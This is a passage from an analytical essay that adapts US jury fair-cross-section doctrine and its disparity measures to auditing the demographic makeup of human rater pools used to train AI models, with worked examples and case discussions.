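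*AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer study of the DICES ratings, checks whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters without losing the judgments they share. Four AI judges passed when the test drew on all the raters together. When it was run separately in each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed, all in the Latine group. This shows that an overall pass can conceal a failure in one group, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding about Latine raters, because it uses the same 22 people.

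HUMAINE is the largest demographic study of actual preferences between chatbots. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each talked to two unnamed models at once and then said which was better. The researchers ranked 28 models overall and within each group. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked second among British people aged 18 to 34 but tenth among those over 55.

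Age, the trait that mattered most in HUMAINE, is one that US courts usually refuse to treat as distinctive. The result should be discounted somewhat. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things. Many of the lower-ranked models were also too close to separate, and small differences in preference can move such models several places. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies research participants and benefits if developers want more varied ones. They did not test gender or education. Even so, HUMAINE is closer to raters' actual task than DICES is, and an auditor who skipped age because courts do would be ignoring the best evidence available.

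*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. The study used 550 raters, mostly American and British, and 2,262 everyday dilemmas. Ten people judged each dilemma by choosing between two actions, one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Average choices differed little between groups. Women favoured the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, while American and English raters both favoured it 42% of the time. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with people aged 18 to 34 favouring the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 favouring it 41% of the time.

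These averages can't show that the groups agreed. Suppose women choose the empathetic action in the first of two dilemmas and men choose it in the second. Both groups score 50% even though they disagreed on both dilemmas. The study does suggest that no group was much more empathetic or impulsive than another overall. To find out whether the groups made the same choices, someone would have to compare them on each dilemma.

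### How a real difference can predict so little

Another way to judge a group's importance is to measure the share of the variation in ratings that it explains, called R². This ranges from 0%, where a rater's demographics don't help predict their ratings, to 100%, where they predict every rating exactly.

In published studies, raters' personal details explain little of the variation in how they judge text. Across the ten datasets of subjective text judgments in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), these details explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%. In a US election survey, by contrast, personal details explained more than 70% of the variation in answers. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which covers tweets in English and Spanish, also treats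 demographic differences as secondary to what the tweet says.

Modest differences between groups can fade when researchers allow for how harshly each person rates. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, had 262 people score online comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Hispanic raters scored them about 0.4 points lower than the comparison group, and Black raters about 0.2 points higher. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed the same ratings but gave each rater a personal baseline, so that one harsh rater's fifty scores no longer counted as fifty independent pieces of evidence about a group. No demographic trait then had a clear effect on its own. Because their method deliberately shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, this result is only weak evidence that the differences don't exist, and better evidence that 262 people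 were too few to establish them.

The DICES figures need similar care. Homan and colleagues fitted a model in which demographics and the phase of data collection together explained 28% of the variation. But some phases used different conversations, so part of that 28% comes from what people were rating. Adding demographics and phase to a model that already accounted for each rater and each conversation raised the explained share only from 58.8% to 60.4%.

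Groups can want different things even when membership explains only a small share of the variation in preferences. Suppose two equally large groups choose between a short answer and a long one, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer the short answer. The overall vote is tied, so the variance of the choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Membership therefore explains 0.01/0.25 = 4% of the variation. Yet knowing a rater's group would let you guess their choice correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%.

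Although the trait explains only 4% of the variation, it can reverse the result. A pool drawn only from the first group prefers the short answer 60% of the time, which gives that answer a lead of about 0.4 points in the Bradley-Terry formula. In a pool drawn only from the second group, that preference falls to 40%, and the long answer leads by the same amount.

The lynching conversation works the same way. About 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters called it unsafe. Although the two groups' majorities disagreed, race explains only about 11% of the variation among those 48 people's ratings.

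R² measures how well demographics predict one person's rating. The gap between group averages is a better measure for an auditor, who wants to know whether leaving a group out would change the totals. R² is still useful as a warning against tokenism. If 40% of a group disagrees with its own majority, a developer who recruits three of its members has a good chance of hearing mostly from the minority. Asking people about their views also improves the predictions. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), a model given raters' demographics predicted their individual scores with an average error of 0.79 points, and adding their survey answers cut the error to 0.69.

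### Overlapping groups and small cells

Some differences appear only in combinations of groups. In one dataset of hate-speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of age alone. But older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, and higher ratings among strong liberals. These patterns largely cancelled out in the overall average, so an auditor who tested age and politics separately would have missed them.

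Combining traits quickly produces many small groups, which are hard to test reliably. Five racial groups, two genders and three age bands make 30 cells, so the 104 people in DICES would average three or four per cell. Even when Prabhakaran and colleagues crossed only age with race, they found some cells too small to test. There were only two White millennials, so their in-group cohesion would have depended on a single pair of people. Testing all 30 cells at the 5% threshold would also produce one or two "significant" groups on average, even if no real differences existed.

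Merging small cells can produce a group that does not count as distinctive. To protect people's privacy, Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters with one who had ticked "other" and two who had declined to state their race. They estimated that this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to withhold a verdict of "safe". The estimate may be sound, but no attribute defines the group, so it fails the first *Price* factor and nobody could recruit more members.

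A better approach is to choose a few combinations in advance, with a reason for each, and then recruit enough people to test them. Suppose two groups split 60–40 in opposite directions on a pair of answers, a gap of 20 points. If the auditor asks ten people from each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 22 points. With 200 from each group, the shift falls to about 5 points. These people only have to take part in the test, so the auditor can run it without changing the developer's pool. If the auditor can't recruit enough people from a group, the report should list that group as untested rather than "not distinctive", because two people are too few to support that finding.

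The auditor should also test each group on the subjects where its experience is most likely to matter, and report the results for those subjects separately. Maurer and colleagues suggest that women may react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution, and recommend having many women of different backgrounds rate such texts. If men and women gave similar answers to a thousand comparisons about spreadsheets and holiday plans, that would not show whether they judge an insult aimed at women similarly. Expertise can also define a group. Nurses, for example, may differ from other raters on questions about medicines and on little else.

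## Measuring how far a group is underrepresented

The second part of the test compares a distinctive group's share of the pool with its share of the benchmark population. *Duren* requires the group's representation to be "fair and reasonable", but the U.S. Supreme Court did not define that standard numerically. Women were more than half of the adults in Jackson County, Missouri, but fewer than one in six people on its venires. That gap was large enough for the Court to call it a "gross discrepancy" without using a formula. Later cases mostly involve smaller groups and smaller gaps, so lower courts and scholars have had to find ways to measure them.

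This section compares the measures using numbers from two cases. In *Duren*, women were 54% of the county's adults but only 14.5% of the people on the venires (741 of 5,119). The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010) concerned Diapolis Smith, a Black man whom an all-white jury convicted in Kent County, Michigan, in 1993. Black people were 7.28% of the county's eligible jurors and 6% of the pool in the six months before the trial. In the formulas below, p is the group's share of the benchmark population and q is its share of the pool.

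### Absolute disparity

**Absolute disparity = p − q**

The gap is 54 − 14.5 = 39.5 percentage points for the women in *Duren* and 7.28 − 6 = 1.28 points for Black jurors in Smith's case.

Courts use this measure more than any other, partly because it takes only one subtraction. They usually look for a gap of at least 10 points, and sometimes even that isn't enough. Welty's *Fair Cross Section* (2010) cites a North Carolina decision that found a 12% disparity insufficient.

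A 10-point threshold can't detect the exclusion of a group that makes up less than 10% of the population. The group's share of the pool can't fall below zero, so its absolute disparity can't exceed its share of the population. If a court shuts out every member of a group that makes up 9% of the community, the disparity is 9 points and the court passes the test.

Michigan asked for this rule in Smith's case. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether a group making up 9% of the population could then go a year without a single juror and raise no suspicion. The state's lawyer agreed that it could. Hannaford-Agor and Waters, in *Safe Harbors from Fair-Cross-Section Challenges* (2011), used the 2000 census to calculate how often this would matter. Black people made up less than 10% of eligible jurors in 2,368 of 3,141 US counties. In about 65% of counties,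 no racial or ethnic minority reached 10%.

The problem would be at least as serious for raters. Deaf people, nurses and wheelchair users each make up a small share of any country's adults, so a pool could exclude all of them and an auditor using the 10-point rule could still report no shortfall.

Absolute disparity also gives the same score to very different situations. *Jury Poker* (Re, 2011) compares a group that makes up 99% of the community and 49% of the venires with one that makes up 50% of the community and none of the venires. The absolute disparity is 50 percentage points in both cases, but a jury of twelve drawn from the first venires would almost certainly include members of the group, while a jury drawn from the second never would.

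### Comparative disparity

**Comparative disparity = (p − q) / p**

Comparative disparity is the fraction of a group's expected members who are missing. In *Duren*, about 73% of the women expected on the venires were missing (39.5/54). In Smith's case, the comparative disparity was about 18% (1.28/7.28).

According to Hannaford-Agor and Waters, courts that discuss a threshold usually mention 50%, but few have adopted one. In *United States v. Royal* (1999), a challenge failed despite a comparative disparity of 61.1% because the absolute disparity was only 2.97 points. In Smith's case, a group of social scientists, statisticians and law professors urged much lower thresholds of 15% for groups that make up at least a tenth of the community and 25% for smaller ones. Re objects that they gave no reason for these figures, under which a pool would fail if a group made up 12% of the community but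 10% of the pool.

Comparative disparity is flawed because it ignores the group's size. Excluding a group completely always gives 100%, whether the group is half the population or one person in a thousand. Hannaford-Agor and Waters give the example of a community that is 2% Asian with a jury pool that is 0.5% Asian, a comparative disparity of 75%. In a city court that calls 10,000 people a year, that is a shortfall of 150 Asian people. In a court that calls 600, it is a shortfall of nine.

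Comparative disparity can make a serious shortfall in a large group look mild. A group that makes up 80% of the population but 60% of the pool has a comparative disparity of 25%, the same as a group that makes up 8% of the population but 6% of the pool. The larger group is short 200 places in every thousand, and the smaller one is short 20.

### The standard deviation test

Neither disparity takes account of luck. Even a perfectly random draw rarely matches the population exactly, and the standard deviation gives the typical size of the mismatch. For a pool of n people:

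**Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))**

A random draw of 5,119 people from the adults of Jackson County would include about 2,764 women on average. The standard deviation is √(5,119 × 0.54 × 0.46), or about 36 women. The actual number was 741, a shortfall of 2,023, which is about 57 standard deviations.

Random selection would produce a gap of two or more standard deviations about 5% of the time, and a gap of three or more about 0.3% of the time. Social scientists usually treat two standard deviations as the threshold, and the Supreme Court has suggested "two or three" in equal protection cases.

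No one gave expert evidence on the standard deviation test in Smith's case, but the record allows a rough calculation for the month his jury was chosen. The pool that month had 158 people, and Smith's expert put the comparative disparity at 34.8%. About 11.5 Black jurors would have been expected, and the pool had seven or eight. The standard deviation is 3.3 people, so the shortfall is only about 1.2 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance, even though about a third of the expected Black jurors were missing.

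Some judges reject the test because a jury pool isn't a random sample. Nash, in *Absolute Disparity at the Absolute Limit* (2026), quotes a federal appeals court that called it "illogical" to apply a theory of random selection to a list after officials have removed unqualified people. Iowa's highest court answered in 2019 that the test is useful because it assumes randomness, which lets a judge see when a pool departs from it. Courts can also adjust the benchmark to count only qualified people.

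The objection is stronger for rater pools, because vendors don't draw raters at random from any population. A gap of ten standard deviations shows that the pool doesn't look like a random sample of the public, which was already known. The result is still useful for ruling out chance as an explanation. Re would use the standard-deviation test only for this purpose and would move it to the third part of the fair cross-section test, which deals with causes.

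The U.S. Supreme Court considered these three measures in *Berghuis* and wrote that "each test is imperfect". It noted that the two disparities can mislead when a group is small, and that no court it knew of had relied on standard deviations alone. It declined to choose among the measures. Smith lost because he had not shown what caused the shortfall.

### Disparity of risk

A defendant may want to know how much a skewed pool changes the twelve-person jury he is likely to get. At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument, Justice Stephen Breyer tried to work this out by imagining an urn of 1,000 balls, 60 of them red. He recalled that if you draw 12 at a time, between a third and a half of the draws will include at least one red ball. The true figure is 52%.

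Peter Detre had already turned the idea into a measure in a 1994 article, which Re explains and develops. If a panel has n members and the group's share is p, the chance that exactly k of them belong to the group is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Disparity of risk is then calculated in four steps:

1. Multiply n by p to find how many members of the group a fair pool would put on the average panel.
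2. For each whole number k below that average, find the chance of a panel with k or fewer members, using the group's share of the population.
3. Repeat the calculation using the group's share of the pool.
4. Subtract the chances in step 2 from those in step 3. The largest difference is the disparity of risk.

Re's main example is a group that makes up 25% of the population but only 15% of the pool. A fair pool would put an average of three members of the group on a jury of twelve, so k can be 0, 1 or 2. The chance that a jury has no members from the group is 3% (0.75^12) with a fair pool and 14% (0.85^12) with the skewed one. The chance of having at most one rises from 16% to 44%. The chance of having fewer than three rises from 39% to 73.5%, a difference of 34.5 points. This is the largest of the three differences, so it is the disparity of risk.

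Detre and Re disagree about how large the disparity of risk must be. Detre set the threshold at 37 points, the disparity in a case he thought nearly every federal appeals court would condemn. In that case, a group that makes up half the population has only 40% of the places on grand juries, the 23-member panels that decide whether to charge someone.

Re replies that many other cases look just as clear but give different thresholds. If the group had been 40% of the population and its share had again fallen by 10 points, the threshold would have been about 30. The disparity also depends on the size of the panel. On a trial jury of twelve, Detre's own example produces a disparity of only about 28 points, which would fail his test.

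Re proposes a threshold of 50 points instead, by analogy with the rule in most civil cases that a claimant must show a wrong was more likely than not. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population and none of the pool. A fair pool would still have left 54% of juries without a member of that group, so the typical defendant probably would not have had one on his jury anyway. If the group makes up 6%, a fair pool would have given most juries at least one member, so the typical defendant has lost something he could reasonably expect. On a jury of twelve, this threshold rules out claims for groups below about 5.7% of the population.

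Fifty points is a demanding standard for large groups. Re calculates that a group making up half the population would have to fall to 31% of the pool before a defendant could complain. He anticipates the objection that a card player who discovered a stacked deck would refuse to pay even if the odds had changed much less. As a fallback, he suggests that 50 points should be enough to prove a shortfall, but not the minimum required.

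He offers a shortcut for courts that don't want to calculate binomial probabilities, for use with groups of up to about 15% of the population. An absolute disparity of 5 percentage points or less never counts, one above 12 points always does, and anything in between counts only if the comparative disparity is at least 75%.

Here is how the two cases come out on each measure:

| Measure | Usual or proposed threshold | *Duren* | *Berghuis* |
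|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute disparity | 10 points | 39.5 points | 1.28 points |
| Comparative disparity | 50% | 73% | 18% |
| Standard deviation test | 2 or 3 | 57 | 1.2 (one month only) |
| Disparity of risk, jury of twelve | 37 points (Detre) or 50 (Re) | 88 points | 7 points |

The last row means that the chance of a jury with three or fewer women rose from 4% to 92% in Jackson County, while the chance of a jury with no Black members rose from 40% to 48% in Kent County. The measures agree in these two cases because the gap is very large in Jackson County and small in Kent County. They disagree in Re's example of a group falling from 25% to 15%. The absolute disparity just reaches its 10-point threshold, but the comparative disparity of 40% and the disparity of risk of 34.5 points are both below theirs.

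### Counting ratings as well as raters

Each person on a venire counts once, but a rater's influence depends on how many ratings they give, because the model learns from the ratings. One rater may judge twenty pairs of answers and another two thousand. A pool can therefore have the right mix of people even though a few of them supply most of the data.

An auditor should calculate the group's share in two ways. Its headcount share is the number of raters in the group divided by the number of raters. If N_i is the number of ratings that rater i gave, the rating-weighted share is

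**Rating-weighted share = sum of N_i over the group's raters / sum of N_i over all raters**

Suppose 100 raters produce 10,000 ratings. Twenty work nearly full time and give 400 each, while the other 80 give 25 each. Thirty of the 100 raters are over 55, and people over 55 also make up 30% of the benchmark population, so there is no disparity by headcount. But only two of the 20 nearly full-time raters are over 55, so the older raters supply 2 × 400 + 28 × 25 = 1,500 ratings, or 15% of the total. Measured by ratings, the absolute disparity is 15 points and the comparative disparity is 50%.

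The same records show how much the data depends on a few people:

**Effective number of raters = (sum of N_i)² / sum of N_i²**

This equals the number of raters if everyone gives the same number of ratings, and is close to 1 if one person gives nearly all of them. In the example, it is 10,000² / (20 × 400² + 80 × 25²) = 100,000,000 / 3,250,000, or about 31. The developer hired 100 people, but the dataset is about as varied as one from 31 people who share the work equally.

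The formula also works within a group. For the 30 older raters, it gives 1,500² / (2 × 400² + 28 × 25²), or about 7. Two people supply more than half of that group's ratings, and if they share an unusual dislike of bullet points, the model may learn that older people dislike them.

The effective number also corrects a serious error in the standard deviation test. An auditor might be tempted to use n = 10,000, since there are 10,000 ratings. But the test assumes separate draws, and 400 ratings from one person tell you only once how old that person is. The standard deviation of a rating-weighted share is instead

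√(p × (1 − p) / effective number of raters).

For the older raters, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 31), or about 8 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is 1.8 standard deviations. Using the 100 raters as n would make it 3.3, and using the 10,000 ratings would make it 33. The shortfall could plausibly be due to chance in which raters did the most rating, but either larger n would make that seem extremely unlikely.

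These measurements are possible only if the developer records which rater gave each rating. The records can use codes instead of names, as long as each rater's code stays the same across batches.

### How many people judge each pair

Disparity of risk also applies to raters when several people judge the same pair of answers, because they form a small panel. If the vendor assigns work at random, the chance that a member of the group fills any one place on the panel equals the group's rating-weighted share.

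Suppose three people judge each pair, and a group makes up 13% of the benchmark population but gives only 5% of the ratings. The chance that none of the three belongs to the group is 0.87³, or 66%, in a fair pool and 0.95³, or 86%, in the actual pool. A fair pool would average 0.39 group members per panel, so zero is the only value of k to check. The disparity of risk is therefore 20 percentage points.

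Developers often have only one person judge each pair. Then the chance that the judge is not from the group is 1 − p with a fair pool and 1 − q with the actual one. The difference is (1 − q) − (1 − p) = p − q, so disparity of risk is the same as absolute disparity.

This makes the thresholds that Detre and Re proposed unsuitable for raters. When a pool leaves a group out completely, the chance that a panel lacks it rises from (1 − p)^n to 100%, and no smaller shortfall can produce a higher disparity of risk. Setting that rise equal to each threshold gives the smallest group that could ever reach it:

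| People judging each pair | Smallest group that can reach 37 points | Smallest group that can reach 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% of the population | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 21% |
| 5 | 9% | 13% |
| 12 (a trial jury) | 4% | 6% |

With three people per pair, a developer could exclude every member of the 13% group and stay below both thresholds. With one person per pair, Re's threshold would protect only groups that make up at least half the population. The 10-point rule, by contrast, protects groups that make up more than 10%.

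Re's reason for choosing 50 points also doesn't apply. He asks what one defendant probably lost at one trial, but a developer trains a model on thousands of pairs, so a modest loss on each adds up to a large and almost certain loss overall. In the example of the 13% group, about 6,600 of 10,000 pairs would have no rater from the group if the pool were fair, compared with about 8,600 with the actual pool. The auditor can report the difference of about 2,000 pairs.

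If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the group may lose more than this suggests. One person on a panel of three can be outvoted, so the group controls the result only when it has at least two places. That would happen on about 460 of the 10,000 pairs with a fair pool, but it happens on only about 70 with the actual pool. Detre's measure doesn't capture this because it includes only numbers below the average.

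### Why pool size misleads

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the benchmark population. Here are three pools in which everyone gives the same number of ratings:

| Raters in the pool | Group's share of the pool | Absolute disparity | Comparative disparity | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 10 points | 100% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5 points | 50% | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 9.7% | 0.3 points | 3% | 3.2 |

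The smallest pool has nobody from the group, yet it is the only one that passes the standard deviation test. The largest has nearly everyone it should and fails. The reason is that the number of standard deviations equals

(p − q) × √(n / (p × (1 − p))),

which grows with the square root of the pool. If the gap stays the same and the pool becomes 100 times larger, the gap becomes ten times as many standard deviations. A developer that collects choices from hundreds of thousands of ordinary users will find that almost every group differs "significantly" from its benchmark, often by an amount too small to matter.

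Courts have encountered both problems. Nash describes a federal case, *Ramseur v. Beyer* (1992), in which the absolute and comparative disparities for Black jurors were borderline but the gap was 28.9 standard deviations. Nash takes this as evidence that the standard deviation test can detect underrepresentation that the other two measures miss. The test did show that chance didn't cause the shortfall, but the shortfall was no larger than the other measures had indicated.

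The opposite problem is more common, because most jury pools are small. Hannaford-Agor and Waters calculated how many people a pool must contain before a comparative disparity of 50% is unlikely to be chance. The minimum is 120 people for a group that makes up 10% of the population, 250 for a 5% group, and 600 for a 2% group. Even at these sizes, the test would miss a group whose true share of the pool is half its share of the population about three times in ten. Half of the local courts in their survey data called 630 qualified jurors or fewer in a year. The lower thresholds that the social scientists proposed in Smith's case would need pools of 1,200 people for a 10% group and 2,500 for a 2% group.

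The sample size for a rater pool is the effective number of raters, which may be much smaller than the headcount. The usual standard deviation formula also becomes unreliable when a random draw would include fewer than about five members of the group. A random draw of 31 effective raters, for example, would include about three members of a group that makes up 10% of the population. An auditor in that position should calculate the exact probability of drawing so few members if all raters give the same number of ratings, or simulate many random pools if they don't.

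A shortfall that could be due to chance matters more for raters than for jurors. A court that happens to draw an unrepresentative venire one month will summon a different one the next, but a developer that happens to get an unrepresentative pool of 20 trains its model on those 20 people's ratings. The missing group is as absent as if the vendor had turned it away. The auditor has counted the whole pool and knows its makeup exactly, but doesn't know whether the same recruitment process would leave the group out again. If none of the 20 raters come from a group that makes up 10% of the population, the process might include the group next time, since a random draw of 20 would miss it about 12% of the time.

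An auditor should therefore decide the second part of the test on the size of the gap alone. Whether chance could explain the gap depends partly on the size of the pool, so using that as the criterion could pass a small pool with a large gap or fail a huge pool with a trivial one.

### Choosing measures and a threshold for raters

Nash argues that courts should consider absolute disparity, comparative disparity and standard deviations together, as Iowa's highest court has allowed since *State v. Plain* (2017). No county in Iowa had a Black population above 10%, so a court relying only on a 10-point rule for absolute disparity could never have found Black jurors underrepresented there. Re objects that courts combining these measures seldom explain what to do when they give conflicting results. For raters, absolute and comparative disparity have more clearly separate uses, because they correspond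 to different harms.

Absolute disparity determines how far the pool's average choice moves. Let g be the share of the group that prefers the shorter of two answers, and o the share of everyone else. A fair pool would prefer it at a rate of p × g + (1 − p) × o, and the actual pool does so at a rate of q × g + (1 − q) × o. Subtracting one from the other gives

**Shift in the average = (p − q) × (g − o)**

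For the group that falls from 13% to 5%, suppose 70% of its members and 40% of other people prefer the short answer. The overall share preferring the short answer then falls by 0.08 × 0.30, or 2.4 percentage points. If the group preferred the short answer at the same rate as everyone else, the overall share would not change, however many of its members were missing. The calculation assumes that the members who take part are typical of their group.

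Comparative disparity measures how much evidence about the group the developer has lost. This group should have supplied 1,300 of 10,000 ratings but supplied 500, a loss of about 62%. The loss matters most on subjects where the group's experience is unusual, such as telephone services for deaf people.

Both figures should use the rating-weighted share, with the headcount reported alongside. A false alarm does little harm in an audit, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for raters than the 50% comparative disparity courts usually mention. Nash argues similarly that a court that protects a group too much only wastes resources, while one that protects it too little can deny someone a fair trial.

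An auditor could reasonably flag any distinctive group with an absolute disparity of at least 10 points or a comparative disparity of at least 25%, the figure the social scientists proposed for small groups. The first limit catches large groups, such as one that falls from 60% to 50%, a comparative disparity of only 17%, and the second catches small ones. Neither limit has a mathematical justification, so the auditor should set both before seeing the data. The auditor should also publish the number of missing ratings next to each result, because a comparative disparity of 40% could mean that 4 ratings are missing or 4,000.

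## Showing that the selection process caused the shortfall

Under the third part of the test, a defendant must show that the shortfall is systematic, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Duren* as "inherent in the particular jury-selection process utilized". A group can also be badly underrepresented by chance, or because of things people do before a court writes to them. This requirement is also useful in an audit of raters, because a developer can't fix a shortfall without knowing which step produced it.

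### How Jackson County lost its women

Each year, Jackson County mailed a questionnaire to people picked at random from the voter list (about 70,000 in 1975). Nothing suggested that women were underrepresented at this stage. In Missouri, 69.9% of women and 71.1% of men were registered to vote, so slightly more than half of the people picked should have been women.

The questionnaire included a paragraph addressed "TO WOMEN", which told any woman who preferred not to serve to fill it in and mail it back. Officials put the remaining names on the jury wheel. Over eight months they summoned 11,197 people from the wheel, of whom 2,992 (26.7%) were women. The summons offered women the exemption again. If a woman ignored it and stayed at home, officials assumed she had claimed the exemption, although no statute told them to. 741 women and 4,378 men appeared, so women made up 14.5% of the venires.

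| Stage | Women's share | Fraction of the share lost since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the county | 54% | |
| Questionnaires mailed | No sign of a shortfall | |
| People summoned | 26.7% | 51% |
| People on the venires | 14.5% | 46% |

The county therefore lost women at two stages, to about the same degree at each. At the last stage, 25% of the women it summoned appeared, compared with 53% of the men.

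Duren also showed that the gap occurred in every weekly venire for nearly a year, with women's share ranging from 7.3% to 21.8%. Chance might explain one such week, but a fair process would not have kept women's share below 22% for months in a county where most adults were women.

Missouri's highest court had objected that Duren never separated the effect of the women's exemption from that of exemptions open to both sexes, such as those for teachers and people over 65. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he didn't have to. All of these exemptions were part of the county's selection process, so the process had caused the shortfall no matter which exemption was responsible. To attribute the shortfall to the neutral exemptions, the state had to prove that they caused it, and it offered no proof. The Civil Jury Project generalizes that a challenger need not identify the mechanism, provided that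 every possible cause lies within the process or under an official's control. An auditor of raters can reason the same way. If a group's share of raters drops from one count to the next, and only a language test and a screening task took place in between, the developer's process caused the drop, even if nobody can tell which test did more.

Justice Rehnquist objected in his dissent that a county whose venires were 15% women had not "excluded" women in any sense he knew. The majority's broader meaning suits raters better, because a screening task may halve a group's share without explicitly barring its members.

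### Why Diapolis Smith lost

Smith had a plausible explanation for the shortage of Black jurors in Kent County. The county supplied jurors to twelve local district courts first and sent whoever was left to the Circuit Court, which tried felonies. Grand Rapids had about 37% of the county's residents but 85% of its Black residents. Smith argued that the Grand Rapids district court was taking Black jurors before the Circuit Court could call them. County officials believed this too, and began supplying the Circuit Court first a month after his jury was chosen.

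Siphoning could explain the entire shortfall in Smith's pool, but only if Grand Rapids used up its jurors much faster than other places did, which Smith did not show. If the county's population was 7.28% Black, the Grand Rapids figures imply that about 17% of the city's residents were Black, compared with less than 2% elsewhere. If every district court took 40% of its local jurors, the people left over would have the same racial mix as the county, and the order of assignment would have no effect. But if Grand Rapids took 60% while the other courts took 40%, about 6% of those left over would be Black, which is the figure in Smith's pool.

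Smith did not show that the selection process caused the shortfall. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Berghuis* that he could have checked whether Grand Rapids needed more jurors per head than other districts, whether Black people were better represented on its venires than on the Circuit Court's, and how the Circuit Court compared with the federal court for the same region. His best evidence was that the comparative disparity fell from 18% to 15.1% after the county reversed the order in which it assigned jurors to courts. About five-sixths of the gap remained, and his lawyer conceded that this was not a big change.

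The ruling does not establish that siphoning was harmless. Smith was asking a federal court to overturn a state court's decision, which a 1996 statute allows only when the state court was wrong beyond reasonable disagreement. The justices decided that Michigan's highest court had reasonably found his evidence too weak. *Systematic Negligence in Jury Operations* (Hannaford-Agor, 2011) describes a similar arrangement in Kalamazoo County, Michigan, where the city's district court used nearly all the jurors who lived in the city. An expert there estimated that this removed 75% of the county's eligible Black residents from the county-wide pool. The harm from the same procedure can range from slight to drastic depending on the place, so an auditor has to measure it.

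### A wrong number in the jury software

Kent County later had a shortfall with a much clearer cause. In April 2001, the county took over its jury software from a private vendor to save money. According to *Garcia-Dorantes v. Warren* (2015), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, one setting was 118,169 when it should have been 453,981, the number of people on the source list.

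The program still chose names at random, but only from the first 118,169 on the list. The list was sorted roughly by ZIP code, and the low-numbered codes were all outside the Grand Rapids area. One low-numbered code's share of the people drawn rose from its usual 3.8% to 10.24%, while a higher-numbered code's share fell from 8.56% to 2.13%. Nobody corrected the mistake until 2002, when Wayne Bentley, a high school teacher on the county's jury commission, studied how few minority jurors were being called. One expert estimated the comparative disparity for Black residents at 42%.

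A jury convicted Antonio Garcia-Dorantes of murder while the fault was active, and he later won his challenge. Nobody had meant to remove Black jurors, and investigators could not establish how the wrong number got there. Unlike Smith, he could identify the exact step in the selection process that caused the shortfall.

The case also shows that random selection protects a group only if its members are on the list when the draw happens. Suppose a vendor emails 5,000 workers at random but closes the project after the first 300 replies. If the email goes out at nine in the morning, few of the 300 will be people with daytime jobs, even though the invitations were random.

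Correcting the fault may not be enough either. Connecticut's federal court, whose software had read the "d" in "Hartford" as "deceased", built a new and representative list. But its clerk kept using the old names and added new ones only when she ran short. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Jackman* (1995), she had taken 78 names from the old pool and 22 from the new list. The trial judge thought the problem was solved because six people turned up from the two cities missing from the old pool. The appeals court reversed the conviction. A list mixed in those proportions would be about 3.8% Black, while 6.34% of adults in the area were Black. A developer that repairs a faulty screening test but keeps most of its old ratings would have the same problem.

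### What the standard deviation test can prove

Direct evidence such as a wrong setting is rare, so challengers usually rely on statistics. Re would use the standard deviation test at this step, because whether luck produced the gap is a question about cause. If luck could easily have produced the gap and there is no direct evidence of a fault, the defendant has not shown that the process caused it.

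Re is right to move the test, but passing it doesn't prove everything a defendant needs to prove. A gap of ten standard deviations rules out chance, but either the court's process or something outside it could have caused the gap. Smith argued that he only had to show that the system, not chance, had produced a persistent gap. He then listed causes, including outdated addresses and the failure to follow up with people who didn't reply. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that none of its precedents clearly established that such a list was enough.

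### Poverty, unanswered letters and neglect

In Kent County, an expert testified that social and economic conditions made Black residents less likely to receive or return the questionnaire and more likely to ask to be excused for hardship. Judges disagree about whether a shortfall of this kind is systematic. Michigan's highest court said it was not, because the county had not created those conditions. A federal appeals court later ruled for Smith, saying that such conditions do count when the "particular system of selecting jurors" makes them relevant. At the time, the county had set jurors' pay at $15 a day and their terms at three weeks, which poverty made hard to accept. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's ruling but left open whether such conditions can make a shortfall systematic.

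Most courts side with Michigan. They treat moving house, not registering to vote and not answering letters as private influences that a court has no duty to counteract. Hannaford-Agor, who directed the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, thinks this gives courts an excuse for bad management. She proposes a standard borrowed from negligence law, under which courts have a duty to run their jury systems competently, judged by professional standards and by what most courts already do. They should update addresses every year, combine several source lists, pursue people who don't reply, and pay jurors enough to let them serve. If a court neglects these steps and a distinctive group is underrepresented as a result, she would count the neglect itself as systematic exclusion.

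She has good evidence that the remedies increase participation. In Eau Claire, Wisconsin, 11% of people failed to respond to the first mailing. A second mailing cut this to 5%, and court orders cut it to under 1%. In Los Angeles, follow-up reduced the share who failed to appear from 41% to 2.7%. Courts that paired short terms of service with higher pay excused 4.1% of jurors, compared with 9.3% in courts that did neither.

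These figures measure how many people took part, not who they were. But a very high response rate limits how skewed the result can be. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the people summoned. If 2.7% of those summoned never respond, and all of them belong to the group, the group will still make up about 18% of those who do. If 41% never respond, the group could have no respondents at all.

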